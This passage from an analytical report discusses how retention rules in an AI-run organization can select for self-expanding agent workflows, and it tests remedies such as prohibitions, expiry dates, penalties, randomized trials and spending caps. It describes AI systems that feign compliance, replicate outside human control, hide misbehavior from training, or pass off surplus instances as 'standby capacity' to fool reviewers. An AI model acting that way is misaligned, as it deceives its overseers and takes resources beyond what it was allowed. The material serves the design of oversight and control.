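Other considerations can't outweigh a flat prohibition, but the prohibition may be wrong. The model covers 139 encounters with one situation. If humans never reward the task there, a learner that starts with no evidence either way breaks the rule 4.5 times on average, while an agent under a prohibition never does. But if humans reward the task 5% of the time, a line of agents under the prohibition lasts only 20 encounters on average. A prohibition therefore suits a rule with no legitimate exceptions, such as "never start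 instances outside the approved account", but not a rule such as "never keep a second review team".

These results come from an idealized model with only two actions. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the option of asking a human, which may be the best choice when an unaddressed decision has high stakes and can wait a day.

### Selecting whole groups

If selection is the cause, the organization can change what it selects as well as the standard it applies. Poultry breeders have tried selecting groups instead of individuals. Hens that share a cage peck and sometimes kill one another, so a breeder who picks hens by their own egg counts may pick some that did well by harming their cagemates. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports a program, begun in 1982, that housed each rooster's daughters together in one cage and selected or rejected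 them as a group.

| Selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since they survived twice as many days while their daily rate of laying rose by about a third. The eggs did not get heavier. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation.

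The experiment had no line selected hen by hen in the same cages, so it can't show how much better group selection is than individual selection. The unselected control hens lived one to a cage, and 9.1% of them died in the sixth generation. The selected hens in shared cages had therefore become about as safe as unselected hens caged alone. But without an unselected line in shared cages, the experiment also can't show whether better feed or care contributed to the fall in mortality from 68%.

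Housing families together probably helped. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on behavior, describes the selected stock as bred on the group performance of kin. Because relatives are alike, cages of relatives differ from one another more than cages of random hens would, which gives selection among cages more variation to act on.

If an organization assembles teams of ten workflows at random, the teams' average leans vary only about a third as much as the leans of individual workflows, so selecting among teams would change the average lean slowly. If each team instead runs copies of a single template, team averages vary as much as individual leans do, and selection among teams can work much faster.

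The group also has to include whoever is harmed by expansion. If teams draw instances from a shared pool, keeping the most productive team may repeat the breeder's mistake with hens by rewarding the team that took the most from the others.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a workflow, budget or instance on a set day unless somebody renews it. Legislatures sometimes use sunset clauses to do the same to public agencies and programs. Expiry dates make ending the default, but their effect on lean depends on which ones are renewed. Suppose all 100 workflows expire, and reviewers renew 90% of the high-lean workflows, perhaps because those are busy, and 60% of the low-lean ones. The average lean rises from 0.50 to 0.54, the same increase as in one round under the old rule.

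Regular reviews may also remove very little, as happened with the revisions of Sweden's transport plan. Other people had already planned around the projects in that plan, so the revisions don't show how an expiry date would affect an agency or a workflow that nothing depends on. But reviews could have the same problem with subsystems that many workflows call.

An expiry date is more likely to help if someone outside the workflow's team decides whether to renew it, and if that reviewer sees how the workflow settles decisions its instructions don't cover. The organization should also compare renewal rates for high-lean and low-lean workflows of similar quality. If, for example, 90% of the high-lean workflows are renewed but only 60% of the low-lean ones, renewal has become the selection mechanism.

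Expiry is riskier for stored memories, because old memories may contain lessons in restraint. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent that remembers everything needs about 1,000 task rewards to reverse a habit formed by 1,000 rewards for good conduct. An agent that gives each new result a weight of one tenth, and so gradually forgets old ones, needs at most seven. Instead of deleting memories by age, an organization could delete those with a suspect origin, such as approvals rated only by the teams that asked for them.

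### When a penalty is too strong

A retention rule can also withhold copies from workflows that reviewers judge self-favoring. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a penalty like this with four types of AI system. A self-directed system uses all its resources to replicate. A compliant one gives up some growth to benefit humans. A "display" type stays self-directed but spends resources to look compliant, and an "escape" type spends resources to replicate outside human control.

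In the numerical example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time but never catch systems that use display or escape. The table shows each type's growth as a share of the maximum.

| Copies withheld from systems judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
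| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-direction remains more profitable. Raising the penalty also hurts compliant systems, because evaluators sometimes penalize them by mistake, and at some point display becomes more profitable than compliance.

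The evaluation's accuracy matters more than this one range suggests. By the same formulas, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% would remove the upper limit, so even the harshest penalty would favor compliance. At an error rate of 30%, no penalty would favor compliance. An organization with money to spend on enforcement may therefore do better to make its reviews more accurate than to make its penalties harsher.

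Lo and Zhao chose these costs for illustration and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The result also depends on display costing more than compliance. In an AI-run organization, display could cost almost nothing, for example if a workflow keeps surplus instances and lists them as "standby capacity". No penalty would then favor real restraint until reviewers learned to recognize those instances as surplus. The concern has some experimental support in work by Baker and colleagues, cited by Lo and Zhao, in which strong training against misbehavior visible in a model's reasoning led the model to conceal it.

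Even a well-judged penalty works only while it is in force. Suppose full compliance reduces growth by 5% in each AI generation and nothing else rewards it. In Lo and Zhao's model, 50 generations after the penalty ends, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems has fallen to about 8% of its starting value. A temporary rule therefore needs a permanent one to follow it. Deleting the most self-favoring workflows is an exception. Selection can't bring back a type that no longer exists, so the effect lasts until rewriting produces new ones.

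### Central control and useful adaptation

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would respond to evasion by closing every route around the controls. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes their view that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under centralized, absolute human control, because imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

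Absolute control within one organization would mean that a single office approves every copy of every workflow, including prompts that agents paste into their notes. This would stop workflows from bypassing the retention rule, provided the office could find every way they are copied. But the office might fall behind on reviews, or approve copies without fully reading them. Requiring approval would also slow the spread of good workflows along with the self-favoring ones.

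Alternatively, the organization could control the totals centrally and leave the choices to the teams. Suppose half of the 100 original workflows are 90% accurate and half are 80% accurate, in equal numbers at each level of lean. Equal copying would keep the average lean at 0.50 but leave average accuracy at 85%. The organization could instead apply its rule separately to the 50 high-lean and 50 low-lean workflows, dropping ten less accurate ones and duplicating ten more accurate ones in each group. Average accuracy would rise to 87% in one round, and the average lean would stay at 0.50.

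This rule requires a measure of each workflow's lean, which costs money and can be wrong. It also assumes that a high lean doesn't make a workflow more accurate. If second review teams really do catch errors, holding lean constant will reduce accuracy somewhat, and the principal should decide whether to accept that.

### Testing the remedy on a random part of the organization

If an organization applies a remedy everywhere and the self-favoring lean falls, something else may have caused the fall. If it starts with the worst teams, they will probably improve anyway, because some were having an unusually bad month. Assigning the remedy to teams at random avoids both problems. When the remedy is a stricter approval bar, forecasts can look more biased even as the organization picks better projects. Comparing decisions on a standard set of cases avoids this problem.

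The investigator should write down what each cause predicts before the trial starts. With two possible remedies, the organization needs four groups of teams. Here are the predictions for the 100-workflow example, if every group starts from the original mix and the trial lasts five rounds:

| Group | Selection is the cause | The model is the cause | Both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old rule | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
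| New model, old rule | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Old model, equal copying | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| New model, equal copying | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No single row is enough to identify the cause. A team with both remedies ends at 0.50 whatever the cause, so an organization that made every change at once would fix the problem without learning which change to keep.

Starting from the original mix makes the trial much more sensitive. Today's mix already has an average lean of 0.65, and the old rule would raise that by only about 0.04 in five rounds because few low-lean workflows remain to be dropped. Suppose there are 40 teams, ten in each group, and the change in a team's average lean has a standard deviation of 0.06. The margin of error for each remedy's average effect is then about 0.04, so the trial could detect a difference of 0.15 but could easily miss one of 0.04.

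Teams should have separate template libraries during the trial, or workflows favored by the old rule will spread to teams that use the new one. The agents' instructions shouldn't reveal which group they are in, because agents may respond to the announcement of a rule as well as to the rule itself. The investigator should measure lean on decisions that the retention rule's reviewers never see. Otherwise, a workflow that shows restraint only in reviewed decisions will count as a success.

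It also helps to keep a random sample of the workflows marked for deletion. If the cleanup script marks 40, the organization can keep eight of them running. If those eight have an average lean of 0.40 on the standard cases and the workflows the script did not mark average 0.62, the script is still removing low-lean workflows, whatever its new settings were meant to do. The organization can also use the eight to see what it loses by deleting such workflows, and can copy them if it later needs to restore the mix. An estimate from only eight workflows will be rough, so it helps to combine the results of several rounds.

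A trial can also end too soon. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations that were made compliant under human control and then released from it. In all three cases, the average share of actions that benefited humans stayed at 0.87 or higher for the first 50 AI generations. It typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to its long-run values of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. In the 100-workflow trial, one round under the old rule raises the average to only 0.54, which is within the margin of error around 0.50. Two rounds raise it to 0.58, so the trial should last at least that long.

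Rare failures can appear well before the average lean shifts. In Brennan and colleagues' model, even the agent that has been rewarded 1,000 times for good conduct will probably break the rule within 37 rounds of task-only rewards. An organization that runs many instances will see a violation sooner. The investigator should therefore track the most extreme decisions in each group as well as the average.

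### When the cause is unknown and waiting is risky

If instances are multiplying or money is running out, the organization should first cap the total. It can require the principal's approval for any net growth in instances, budget or licenses. A cap limits the damage whatever the cause, and the organization can lift it in a day. If an even-handed decision-maker would have a lean of 0.50, then 1,000 decisions at a lean of 0.65 produce 150 extra expansions, and changing the model or the retention rule afterward won't undo them. The cap will also block some growth the organization needs, so the principal should grant exceptions and record the reasons.

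Next, the organization should suspend automatic deletion and copying. Stopping deletion is more urgent, because deletion destroys both the evidence of selection and the workflows needed to restore the original mix. The organization should also save the current model version, or at least its answers to a standard set of decisions, before anyone replaces the model. For now, any new expansion should end after 30 days unless a person renews it. This temporary rule is better than telling agents to change nothing, which would protect every surplus team. Harsh penalties are a poor choice at this stage, because nobody yet knows how accurately reviewers can recognize a self-favoring workflow.

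Separating the agents that propose expansions from those that check them also doesn't require knowing the cause. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system built this way. One agent drafts, another checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The software enforces these limits, so an agent can't ignore them as it might ignore an instruction. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified as fabricated 52% of the drafts it reviewed. The system completed 69% of its projects, at an average cost of $0.29 each.

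Waites presents these as observations of a working system, not a controlled experiment, and every agent used models from the same family. The figures don't show how much better the divided system did than a single agent would have. Still, an organization could use the same design to hide from the checking agent which team would benefit from an expansion. This would help if the checking agent favored its own side, but not if it was reluctant to close any team at all.

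While the cap is in place, the investigator can run old and retained workflows with two models in a sandbox. This is much faster than the randomized trial because it requires no new rounds of copying. If the model accounts for most of the difference, the organization can replace it or change its instructions. If the workflows account for most of it, the organization can restore the earlier mix and change the retention rule, or rewrite the templates if their wording changed. It can then lift the cap in a random half of the teams and compare their growth with their workload before lifting it in the rest.
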